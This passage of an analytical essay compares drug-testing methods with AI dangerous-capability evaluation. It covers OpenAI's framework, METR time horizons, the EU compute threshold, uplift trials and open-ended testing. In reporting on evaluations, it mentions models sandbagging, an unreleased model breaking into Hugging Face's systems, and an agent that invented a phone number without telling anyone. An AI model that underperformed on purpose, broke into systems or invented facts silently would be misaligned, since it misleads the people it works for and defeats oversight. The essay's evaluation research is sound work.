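AI developers revise their lists too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists plans for periodic updates as one of the elements these policies share. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. If revisions came every 16 months, the average time from the appearance of a new danger to the next revision would be eight months. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025 and again in April 2026, which gives an average of about three and a half months. But a revision may not add any dangers to the list. Google's 2026 changes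 included a new capability level to track within certain existing domains.

The formula is less reliable for AI because capabilities tend to arrive with new models instead of evenly through the year, and rapid progress makes each month of delay matter more. But a developer can add a test within an existing category at any time. Anthropic did not have to rewrite its policy before releasing a cryptanalysis benchmark. OpenAI also allows itself to revise its categories whenever it learns something important.

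### How OpenAI decides what to list

OpenAI's current criteria come from the April 2025 version of the framework. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
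3. **Severe:** The harm could reach the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** People could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost, or with the same limited skills, using the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the change. Some welcomed the clearer categories and the attention to new threats, such as models that copy themselves. Others objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, which the first version had tracked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considered the removal a serious mistake and thought persuasion should at least have remained a subject of research.

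OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion is better evidence that its bar for severity is high than that it could not measure the danger. It had already been rating its models on persuasion, and recent ones had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In explaining the decision, OpenAI emphasises that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

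A list with a lower threshold for harm can include more risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, includes harmful manipulation. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

### Dangers that nobody can yet measure

The "measurable" criterion can exclude a danger because testers don't understand it, even though that danger could be worse than the ones they do understand. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its main list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining the material for a bomb. As a result, the framework has no threshold for help with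 one of the most destructive technologies in existence.

The best argument for a fixed list is that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. If OpenAI promised to halt development at some level of nuclear capability but had no test for that level, it would have to either halt on a guess or continue without knowing whether it had broken its promise.

OpenAI does not ignore what it leaves off the main list. It keeps a second list of research categories, which covers:

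- nuclear and radiological weapons
- acting for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- surviving and spreading without human help
- undermining safeguards

OpenAI promises to work out how each of these categories could cause harm, develop ways to measure it, and share summaries of its findings where it can. Some of the categories already affect its decisions. For example, if a model appears to underperform deliberately, OpenAI must either find a way around this or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

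It is sensible to require that a danger be measurable before setting a threshold that can stop a project, but developers should still investigate dangers they cannot yet measure. OpenAI's two lists largely follow this distinction. The American drug list similarly includes drugs with provisional reporting limits and a tier for drugs that laboratories are only asked to consider. A developer could likewise set a rough threshold for a poorly understood danger and improve it later. OpenAI has begun to do this in its governance framework, where most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

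This answers the objection only for dangers that somebody has named. Every research category has a name, and developers' frameworks promise almost no search for unnamed dangers, as their low scores for finding unknown risks show.

A danger can surprise evaluators even when it is on their list. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cyberattack was on the list, but OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

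In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for going beyond the current version. It mostly describes changes to security and monitoring during training, and it does not propose abandoning named thresholds. One of those thresholds had just proved useful, because OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools after deciding on August 7 that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

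## The case for testing by class or effect

Supporters of broader rules want them to name a chemical family, or an effect on the body, instead of single substances. A rule that names a family covers a new member as soon as someone makes it, while even a list that laboratories revise every three months lags behind the drug market. Lawmakers have adopted this idea more readily than laboratories have, and a law against a family of drugs does not provide a test for it.

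### Laws that name a family

Anti-doping rules use some of the broadest wording. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Prohibited List for 2026 names dozens of anabolic steroids and then adds "other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". A new steroid is therefore banned if it resembles a named one in either respect. John McEwen was suspended under general wording of this kind.

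A narrower rule in American drug law, passed in 1986, lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a controlled one, but in each case they have to prove points about both its structure and its effect on the mind. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* notes that some synthetic drugs may not qualify, for example because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several drug classes.

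In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tried a simpler rule for fentanyl. It temporarily banned every substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless the law already controlled it. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement then came across fewer fentanyl relatives that were not individually listed, but it did not determine why.

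A chemical definition can be too broad, because a molecule may resemble fentanyl without being dangerous. Two of fentanyl's relatives turned out to have no potential for abuse, and the DEA's definition excludes them. Others that nobody has studied could be harmless or even useful as medicines. Civil rights groups told GAO that people might go to prison over harmless substances. Scientists complained about how long it takes to get permission to study a banned drug, although the DEA had approved all 28 who applied.

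A general definition can also be too narrow. Britain banned nitazenes under one on January 15, 2025. By that October, the government's drug advisers were monitoring newly detected nitazenes that the definition did not cover, according to ACMD (2025).

Listing drugs by name has worse gaps. In July 2026 the DEA moved to ban four orphines, but its list was incomplete before the ban began. *Weekly Briefing Issue 292* (2026), from the American early warning network NDEWS, reported the decision alongside a New York State health alert about a fifth orphine, which a laboratory had identified in late June in a sample collected in April.

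### China's bans on whole families

China's laws matter far beyond its borders because its chemical industry has supplied much of the world's illicit synthetic opioids. It has now banned four families of drugs as classes:

| Family | Year of the ban |
|---|---|
| Fentanyls | 2019 |
| Synthetic cannabinoids | 2021 |
| Nitazenes | 2025 |
| Orphines | 2026 |

The fentanyl ban has the longest record. It closed one supply route almost completely, but for several years it did not reduce deaths. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States came from China. Since the ban, they have found almost none coming directly from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). But production moved to Mexico, where criminal groups make fentanyl largely from Chinese ingredients. American deaths from synthetic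 opioids peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023, four years after the ban, then fell to about 37,400 in 2025.

China first tried to control nitazenes by naming individual drugs. In 2024 it listed ten of the most common ones, according to *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. A year later it banned the whole family, effective July 1, 2025. Shan Yehua, a senior Chinese drug control official, said new substitutes had appeared for the substances regulated the year before (Wang, 2025, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*). The argument for class rules is that lists of named drugs go out of date quickly, as this one did within a year.

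Some researchers expected whole families of drugs to be replaced in the same way. TalkingDrugs' *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?* quotes Marthe Vandeputte, who helped test the nitazene strips in Belgium. She considered China's nitazene ban comprehensive but saw signs that orphines might become the next common family. Jason Eligh, an expert on organised crime, thought nitazene production might instead move abroad, as fentanyl production had.

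Orphines did become more common, and Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026) reports that China banned that family too, from October 1, 2026.

### Did the nitazene ban cause the rise of orphines?

A January 2026 Colombo Plan health alert describes orphines as the replacement for nitazenes after China's ban. Figures from before and after the ban seem to fit that description, both in the United States (Moens) and in Europe (EUDA's *Cychlorphine*, 2026).

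| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitazene reports from laboratories in Ohio | 761 | 188 |
| Nitazene reports from laboratories in Florida | 190 | 85 |
| Orphine reports from US laboratories | 17 | 165 |
| Cychlorphine seizures in the EU and Norway | 18 | 142 |
| Used syringes in Latvia containing cychlorphine (November and December) | 6% | 56% |

China's class ban on nitazenes cannot have started the rise in orphines, because that rise was already under way. Countries had been reporting one orphine, brorphine, since 2019. Cychlorphine, now the most commonly reported orphine, may have reached Europe by June 2024, a year before the ban. It was in 10 of the 181 syringes collected in Latvia at the end of 2024.

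China's earlier listing of ten nitazenes might have helped start the shift to cychlorphine. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness* warned that the listing could push the market towards other families of opioids. But if the ten were among the 46 substances that China brought under control on July 1, 2024, the first European samples of cychlorphine may predate this listing too.

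The class ban could still have made orphines spread faster. Of the 31 European deaths with confirmed exposure to cychlorphine, one was in August 2024 and the other 30 were after July 2025. EUDA concludes only that the increase "may be linked in part" to the ban. This caution seems right, because use of a drug can grow very quickly from a low base without any change in the law, and yearly totals do not show whether growth sped up in July.

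Better testing probably accounts for some of the rise. The Colombo Plan links the growing number of known orphines to the wider availability of reference standards. A laboratory that bought a cychlorphine standard in 2025 would report its first cases that year even if the drug had already been around. Better testing is less likely to explain the Latvian syringes, where the share rose ninefold in 12 months, unless the laboratory changed its methods.

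The American figures also suggest that orphines replaced only some of the missing nitazenes. Reports of nitazenes in Ohio alone fell by 573 between 2024 and 2025, while reports of orphines rose by 148 nationwide. Laboratories that could not detect orphines would have missed some, so the real increase was probably larger. But on these numbers, many nitazene users must have gone back to fentanyl, switched to something else or stopped. Moens also mentions local measures in the United States that may have reduced the supply of nitazenes.

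China's ban probably cut the supply of nitazenes and sped up their replacement by other drugs, which had already begun. That is a benefit if the replacement is less common or less dangerous than the original. It is hard to see a benefit in Tennessee, where 71 people had died in overdoses involving orphines by November 2026.

### Banned drugs that tests still miss

*Cychlorphine* (Kusko and Aldy, 2026) describes a young adult whom an ambulance crew found unconscious and barely breathing. The hospital's urine screen was negative for fentanyl, opiates, oxycodone and methadone. The patient denied taking any opioid and reported using only alprazolam, a sedative. A specialist laboratory later found cychlorphine in the blood.

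A ban on orphines would not have changed the result of that urine screen, because the antibodies in the hospital's tests bind to other molecules. Laboratories with better equipment may miss cychlorphine too. They use shared databases of drug measurements for preliminary screening, and UNODC (2026) reports gaps in those databases.

The law can therefore cover a drug years before most laboratories can find it. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) found that current technology can often identify new drugs, but forensic laboratories without enough staff may struggle to adopt it.

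The ambulance crew gave the patient naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and the patient reportedly became more alert. Naloxone does little for someone who has not taken an opioid, so the response suggested that the patient had taken one, although it did not show which. This was better evidence than the urine screen provided. Doctors treat opioid overdoses this way every day without waiting to identify the drug.

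### A test for anything that acts like an opioid

Some laboratories have built a blood test on the same principle. All the opioids discussed here, from morphine to the orphines, act mainly by activating one protein on the surface of nerve cells, the mu-opioid receptor. A test that responds to this activation can work even when the laboratory does not know the drug's structure.

Cannaert, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018), in *Activity-Based Concept to Screen Biological Matrices for Opiates and (Synthetic) Opioids*, built such a test from living cells. They gave the cells the human receptor and a light-producing enzyme split in two. They attached one half of the enzyme to the receptor and the other to a protein that moves to the receptor when a drug activates it. When the halves meet, the enzyme works again and the cells glow, with more activation producing more light.

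The team tried the assay on 107 blood samples from dead people:

| Samples | Number | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| With U-47700, a synthetic opioid | 8 | 8 |
| With furanylfentanyl, a relative of fentanyl | 22 | 21 |
| With other opioids | 10 | 5 |
| With synthetic opioids and naloxone | 8 | 0 |
| Without opioids | 59 | 4 |

The researchers excluded eight samples containing naloxone because it stops opioids from activating the receptor. The assay detected 34 of the remaining 40 opioid cases (85%), or 34 of 48 (71%) if the excluded samples are counted. The lower figure is the better guide to overdose deaths, since ambulance crews give naloxone to many people who later die. The false positive rate was 4 in 59, or about 7%.

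Some of the five misses among the other opioids had a good explanation. In some samples the drug's concentration was below one nanogram per millilitre. In others the drug was present in a mirror-image form that does not activate the receptor, so a negative result was arguably correct, although an ordinary drug test would have reported the drug as present.

A false positive rate of 7% is tolerable when many samples contain an opioid, but not when few do. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 samples, 50 of which contain an opioid. At the rates above, leaving out naloxone, the assay would flag about 43 of the 50 and about 64 of the other 950, so most of its positives would be false. The laboratory would need a second test to tell the true positives from the false ones, and that test would have to identify a drug that might not be on any list.

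The assay should respond to nitazenes and orphines, because both families activate the receptor. This is a large gain over a nitazene strip. But the laboratory still has to choose which effects to test for. This assay would not respond to medetomidine, a sedative that UNODC reports in mixtures with cychlorphine, because medetomidine acts on another receptor.

### Watching what a program does

Antivirus companies can test for effects too, by watching a program while it runs. Ransomware is a good example, because all of it has to do much the same thing. It encrypts the victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key.

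*CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (Scaife, Carter and colleagues, 2016) describes a ransomware detector that watches files and ignores the program's code. It looks for changes such as a document that suddenly no longer has a document's format, or contents that become much closer to random. One such change is weak evidence, but many in a short time suggest ransomware, and the detector then stops the program.

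The detector stopped all 492 ransomware samples in the trial. The team also ran 30 ordinary Windows programs, and the detector flagged one, a file compression tool. Like encryption, compression makes many readable files look random, so the detector correctly identified the effect but could not determine whether the user wanted it. One false alarm in 30 is about 3%, but with so few programs the true rate could be as high as 17%.

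The detector also has to let the ransomware start damaging files. In the median case, the victim lost 10 of about 5,100 files before the detector stopped the program. A blood assay does no such harm, because the drug acts on cells in a dish. A company can reduce the harm by running a suspicious file on an isolated machine first, but that takes time, and the program may behave differently there.

Commercial antivirus products check a program's behaviour last, after scans that take less computing. In the AV-Comparatives test of March 2026, when the remaining files were run, the average product stopped about 93% of the malware its scans had missed. This is good evidence that the two approaches work better together, although the products may also have used other information while the files ran. The ransomware detector alone would not catch a program that copied passwords and left every file unchanged.

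### Trials of whether a model helps people

The closest counterpart for AI is a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups. One group may use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. The uplift is the difference in how well they do:

**uplift = share succeeding with the model − share succeeding without it**

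A trial like this measures the result rather than the knowledge behind it. A multiple-choice test on virology can show only whether a model knows the facts in the questions. In a trial, the model might spot a mistake in a photograph or persuade a discouraged novice to try again, and that help would count even if nobody had thought to test for it. The control group also shows what people could have done without the model, much as clean samples provide a baseline for a drug test.

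The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which found no significant effect, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025, with tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. With so few successes, the models' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from lowering the success rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6, which would nearly double the novices' chances. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though this difference could be due to chance.

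The trial gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into capable virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. A larger trial could, but it would cost more and take longer, and developers already had newer models by the time this trial's results appeared in 2026.

The uplift was much clearer in the study of written plans for recovering a virus, where a model multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. If 10% of people could write a feasible plan without a model, about 34% could do so with one. But an uplift trial covers only the harm its designers chose. Virology trials would not have revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in ciphers.

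### How long a task a model can finish

METR's measure of task length is broader because it does not refer to any particular danger. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They took 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The times ranged from a few seconds to many hours. They then had AI models try the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form, the curve is:

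**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)**

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon and a *k* of 1 would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, but only 20% of those that take four hours. The horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the model works.

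The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have much longer horizons. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was nearly five hours, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

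A long horizon is a useful warning sign of dangers that nobody has named. Many serious harms require a long series of steps, and a model that loses track of a task after ten minutes is unlikely to complete those steps alone. If a model's horizon suddenly rose from an hour to a week, its developer would have reason to look for new dangers even if every existing test gave the same result as before.

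But the measure would miss a model that could do great harm with a short answer, because a person who already has the skills and equipment may need only one missing fact. The horizon also varies by task. When METR looked at other fields in 2025, it found much shorter horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking than for software, so a figure based on programming may be a poor guide to chemistry. And a long horizon does not distinguish a model that can run a cyberattack from one that can only write a large accounting program, just as the ransomware detector did not distinguish ransomware from a compression tool.

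### The EU's threshold for training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses an even broader class. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and then by six:

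**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Adding two trillion tokens would bring the total slightly above it.

This rule has advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which dangers matter or elicit the model's capabilities. The rule also covers new kinds of danger, provided they come with a large model.

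The threshold's weakness is that the class of models above it keeps growing. When lawmakers chose the number, only a handful of models exceeded it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the EU code warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. They had written the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

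The AI Act is concerned with risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ operations, but as computing becomes cheaper, companies well behind the leaders can afford that many too. If 200 models exceeded the threshold and 20 of them were near the frontier, 90% of the models above it would be ones the rule was not written for. These numbers are invented, but the drafters' warning implies something similar.

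Each extra model takes time, because its developer must fully assess its risks and report to the EU's AI Office. The drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If the unit had 200 models to oversee, each person would have two, and the most dangerous models would get no more attention than the rest unless the office found another way to rank them.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a future model under the threshold may be more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer, and neither adds to its training compute. Raising the threshold would catch fewer harmless models, but it would also let through more of the dangerous ones.

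The drafters' proposals would make the threshold work more like the first stage of a drug test. They suggested updating the number and giving companies a fast way to show that a model above it does not pose a systemic risk. This would act like a confirmatory test, which a broad first test needs far more than a narrow one does. They also suggested basing thresholds partly on capabilities, but the Commission would then be working from a list again, because it would have to decide which capabilities to measure.

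## The case for searching without a list

Testing for a class or an effect still requires deciding in advance which one matters. In an untargeted search, a laboratory first records everything it can about a sample and then looks for anything unusual, so it may find a drug that nobody has named. AI researchers have begun to search in similar ways, by giving a model broad or unplanned tasks and studying what it does.

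### Recording every signal in a sample

Laboratories usually search for unknown drugs with high-resolution mass spectrometry, which measures a molecule's mass to several decimal places. This precision helps distinguish molecules that have nearly the same mass but contain different atoms. For example, carbon monoxide and nitrogen both have a mass of about 28 units, but more exactly, 27.995 and 28.006. Analysts can use such differences to work out which atoms an unknown molecule probably contains, even if no laboratory has measured it before.

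A search has five main steps:

1. An analyst extracts the drugs from blood or urine, and the instrument measures the mass of every molecule it can detect.
2. The instrument breaks the molecules up and measures the fragments.
3. Software compares the results with a library of known drugs.
4. Analysts examine the signals that match nothing in the library and propose an identity for any that look like a drug.
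5. They confirm the identity by running a reference standard through the same instrument.

In the second step, some methods fragment only the strongest signals, so they can miss a potent drug present in a tiny amount. Other methods fragment everything, often one range of masses after another. Klingberg, Keen and colleagues (2022), in *Developments in high-resolution mass spectrometric analyses of new psychoactive substances*, explain that this gives a fuller record, which analysts can search again later.

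Even a signal that matches nothing can be informative. Drugs from one family tend to break in the same places, so a fragment also seen in fentanyl may indicate that an unknown drug is related to it. Software can also link molecules with similar fragments in a network. If all the molecules linked to an unknown one are benzodiazepines, it is probably one too.

But this kind of search still depends on lists at several points. The usual extraction methods favour certain groups, such as acidic or basic drugs, so some molecules never reach the instrument. The library is itself a list, although a long one. The final step needs a reference standard, and Klingberg and colleagues note that a standard often becomes available only after a considerable delay from a drug's first use.

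### New drugs in discarded samples

Alex Krotulski, later the lead author of the American drug recommendations, tried this approach on 3,543 discarded extracts from routine casework at a forensic toxicology laboratory (Krotulski, 2019, *A More Timely Process for Identifying and Analyzing Trends*). The instrument fragmented everything in each extract, and Krotulski compared the results with a library of more than 800 substances. The search found 21 emerging substances, including opioids, stimulants, hallucinogens and a benzodiazepine.

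It is unclear how many of the 21 were new finds. Krotulski, Varnum and Logan (2019) write in the summary of their journal paper on this work that the team detected more than 20 drugs for the first time. In the dissertation, Krotulski says this of only some of them and identifies five. The dissertation's more modest claim is safer to rely on.

Krotulski also worked out how the body breaks down those five drugs. This involved producing the likely breakdown products in laboratory experiments, then searching the data from the real samples to find which of them occur in people. One of the main results of this untargeted search was a set of breakdown products that other laboratories can add to their own lists, which lets them detect a drug for longer after somebody has taken it.

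The study cannot show how many dangerous cases ordinary panels miss, because the samples came from high-risk groups and the figure of 21 is a count of substances, not people. But it is good evidence that leftover samples from a working laboratory can contain drugs that are just reaching the market.

### Assigning an unknown drug to a class

If no reference standard exists, a laboratory may still be able to tell what kind of drug it has found. Bracaglia, Gamberoni and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Independent Modeling of Class Analogies*, built a statistical model for each of nine drug classes. They measured 159 known drugs and described each by eight numbers: its mass, the time it took to pass through the column, the masses of its three strongest fragments, and the mass lost in producing each one.

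Each model describes the normal range for one class. A drug matches the class if it falls within that range, so an unknown drug may match one class, several or none.

The team built the models with 122 of the drugs and tested them on the other 37. Every model accepted all the test drugs that belonged to its class, and most were good at rejecting the rest. But the model for tryptamines, a group of hallucinogens, wrongly accepted 36.6% of the drugs from other classes, and the one for phenethylamines wrongly accepted 33.3%. Bracaglia and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples of these two classes.

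The perfect sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 37 drugs belong to at least nine classes, which is only about four drugs per class. A model that accepts four out of four could have a true sensitivity as low as 40%.

Three seized samples gave mixed results. All nine models correctly rejected the steroid. The phenethylamine matched its own class but also two others, and the synthetic cannabinoid matched its own class and a closely related one.

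None of the nine models covered orphines, because the team had too few of these drugs to build a model for them. An orphine might match nothing, just as the steroid did, and an analyst who relied only on the models could dismiss it. The method can recognise a new drug from a known class, but somebody still has to decide which classes to include.

### Why most alarms may be false

A search that flags anything unusual will also flag many harmless things, and this matters most when dangerous cases are rare. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

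**share of alarms that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous (*p* = 0.001), that the search detects 95% of dangerous cases (sensitivity *s* = 0.95), and that it flags 1% of harmless ones (false positive rate *f* = 0.01). Out of 100,000 cases, the search flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

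Higher sensitivity would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the search detected every dangerous case, that share would still be about 9%. To make half the alarms real, the laboratory would have to cut the false positive rate to about a tenth of its original level.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for intruders. A network produces an enormous number of events, nearly all of them harmless, so even a very low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are real attacks. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

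The problem is worse for an untargeted search because it examines many signals in each sample. If a sample produces 2,000 signals and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, the average sample will have two false alarms. The class models would also produce false alarms. At the rates above, if 50 of 1,000 unknown drugs were tryptamines, the tryptamine model would flag all 50 but also about 348 others, so only one match in eight would be correct.

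Laboratories can reduce the problem in two ways. One is to follow the search with a second test. If that test has the same error rates as the search, and its errors are unrelated to the search's errors, about 100 of the original 1,094 alarms remain, of which 90 are real and 10 are false. For a new drug, though, the best second test requires a reference standard that may not exist.

The other way is to search only where there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose a hospital sends a laboratory only samples from patients who seem to have taken an opioid but tested negative, and 1 in 10 of them took an unlisted opioid. With the original error rates, about 91% of the alarms would be real. The young adult whose hospital urine screen missed cychlorphine was one such patient.

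False alarms in AI testing can take a long time to rule out. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in Claude's attack on weakened AES. If 9% of such alarms were real and each took a month to check, the pair would spend about a year checking alarms for each real one they found. Most false alarms would probably take less time to dismiss, but a developer that searched widely would still need many experts to check the results.

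### Giving an AI agent a real task

An AI agent leaves a log of its actions, which researchers can read much as an analyst reads the full record of a blood sample. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend testing agents on a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and studying the logs closely instead of relying on a score. People may help the agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a check that the user is human.

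In May 2026 the team published its first such test. It asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Benchmarks had already shown that agents could write software, but it was much less clear whether they could also deal with certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and several days of review.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent could not find login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision.

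Some of the most interesting findings were in the logs. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up without telling anyone, although it had asked for help with the login details. It also reorganised its work while it waited, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed both, and also that the app's sound switch did nothing.

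The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. So the episode shows that the agent could invent a number, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

To make their findings easier to check, the researchers logged the agent's actions, took screenshots, recorded every human intervention and released the full logs. They also ran two rehearsals to find faults in the set-up. Outsiders can examine the conclusions but cannot repeat the run exactly, because the App Store and the internet keep changing.

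Reading a log also does not guarantee that anyone will notice what matters. Nobody spotted the invented phone number until after the event. Kapoor and colleagues warn that logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. They suggest having a second AI agent watch for anything odd during the run, but such a monitor would also raise false alarms.

The researchers also chose the task in advance, so they could discover anything the agent did while publishing an app, but not an unrelated ability such as breaking a cipher.

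### AI models that invent the tests

Another AI model can choose the tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, called the scientist, creates tasks for the model under test, called the subject. The scientist looks at some earlier tasks, invents a new one and writes code to set and score it. It discards any new task that is too similar to an old one. The subject tries each remaining task several times, and the system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

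The team ran 5,000 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, which produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the team could not find online, but it failed a three-step editing exercise because it did not replace "dog" with "cat". Few people would think to include such an exercise in a benchmark for a model that can solve the puzzle.

In an online survey by Lu and colleagues, participants judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. If that rate holds for all 1,330 tasks, about 100 were flawed. The participants also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and the automatic scores agreed fairly well with their judgements. The F1 score was 0.86 out of 1. It combines the share of "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers that the scoring system recognised.

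The errors tended to be in GPT-4o's favour. More seriously, agreement was lower on the tasks that people found very difficult. A new dangerous capability would probably show up in such tasks, and the participants' own judgements of them may also be less reliable. Lu and colleagues mostly highlight discoveries involving harmless puzzles and writing tasks, so their study is better evidence that a model can find surprises than that it can find dangerous capabilities.

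The choice of scientist made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had generated for itself, and they were more varied and unusual. The counts are not strictly comparable, because each scientist judges which of its own tasks are new. But GPT-4o's search clearly missed many tasks that another model could generate. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which would widen the search but not make it complete.

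Even at the end of the run, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, compared with about 27% over the whole run. Current models are far more capable than either of these scientist models and could probably invent and judge much harder tasks. Lu and colleagues still advise developers to use the method alongside their existing safety tests.

### Open-ended red teaming

People can also probe a model freely and report anything that worries them. In April 2025, expert testers doing this felt that something was off about ChatGPT's behaviour. They had picked up a problem that none of OpenAI's launch tests measured.

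Many red teams look for new ways to make a model produce a known kind of harm, and researchers have built software that automates this. Lu and colleagues point out that such software makes existing safety checks more thorough but does not create tasks that might reveal completely unknown capabilities. According to Kapoor and colleagues, independent evaluations often find things that developers' own red teams miss when those teams concentrate on known threats, though they give no figures for this. They ask developers to give outsiders early access to models and protection from legal action.

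A tester's impression can be hard to check, because somebody has to reproduce the behaviour, describe it precisely and find out how common it is. Open-ended red teaming therefore works best when someone can quickly turn an odd impression into a proper test. That test can then go on the list for every later model.

### What an empty search shows

Testers who search and find nothing have learned something, and probability theory gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose they give a model 300 chemistry problems, chosen at random from a very large collection, and none reveals a dangerous ability. If 1% of the problems in the collection would reveal one, the chance of drawing 300 that do not is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. For other numbers of probes, a simple approximation is:

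**upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of probes**

This holds only if the probes are independent. If the testers thought of ten problems and worded each one in 30 ways, and the wording made no difference to the result, they would have only ten independent probes, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

The testers must also recognise a dangerous ability whenever a probe touches on one. If they notice it only half the time, the limit for 300 probes doubles to 2%. Weak elicitation can make the limit meaningless, as it would have in Claude's first runs on AES.

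A limit of 1% may not be reassuring either. If people send a model a million chemistry problems, a rate of 0.5%, which is within that limit, would mean 5,000 dangerous results. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million probes, all finding nothing dangerous. And somebody who wants to cause harm will keep trying whatever seems most promising rather than choosing problems at random.

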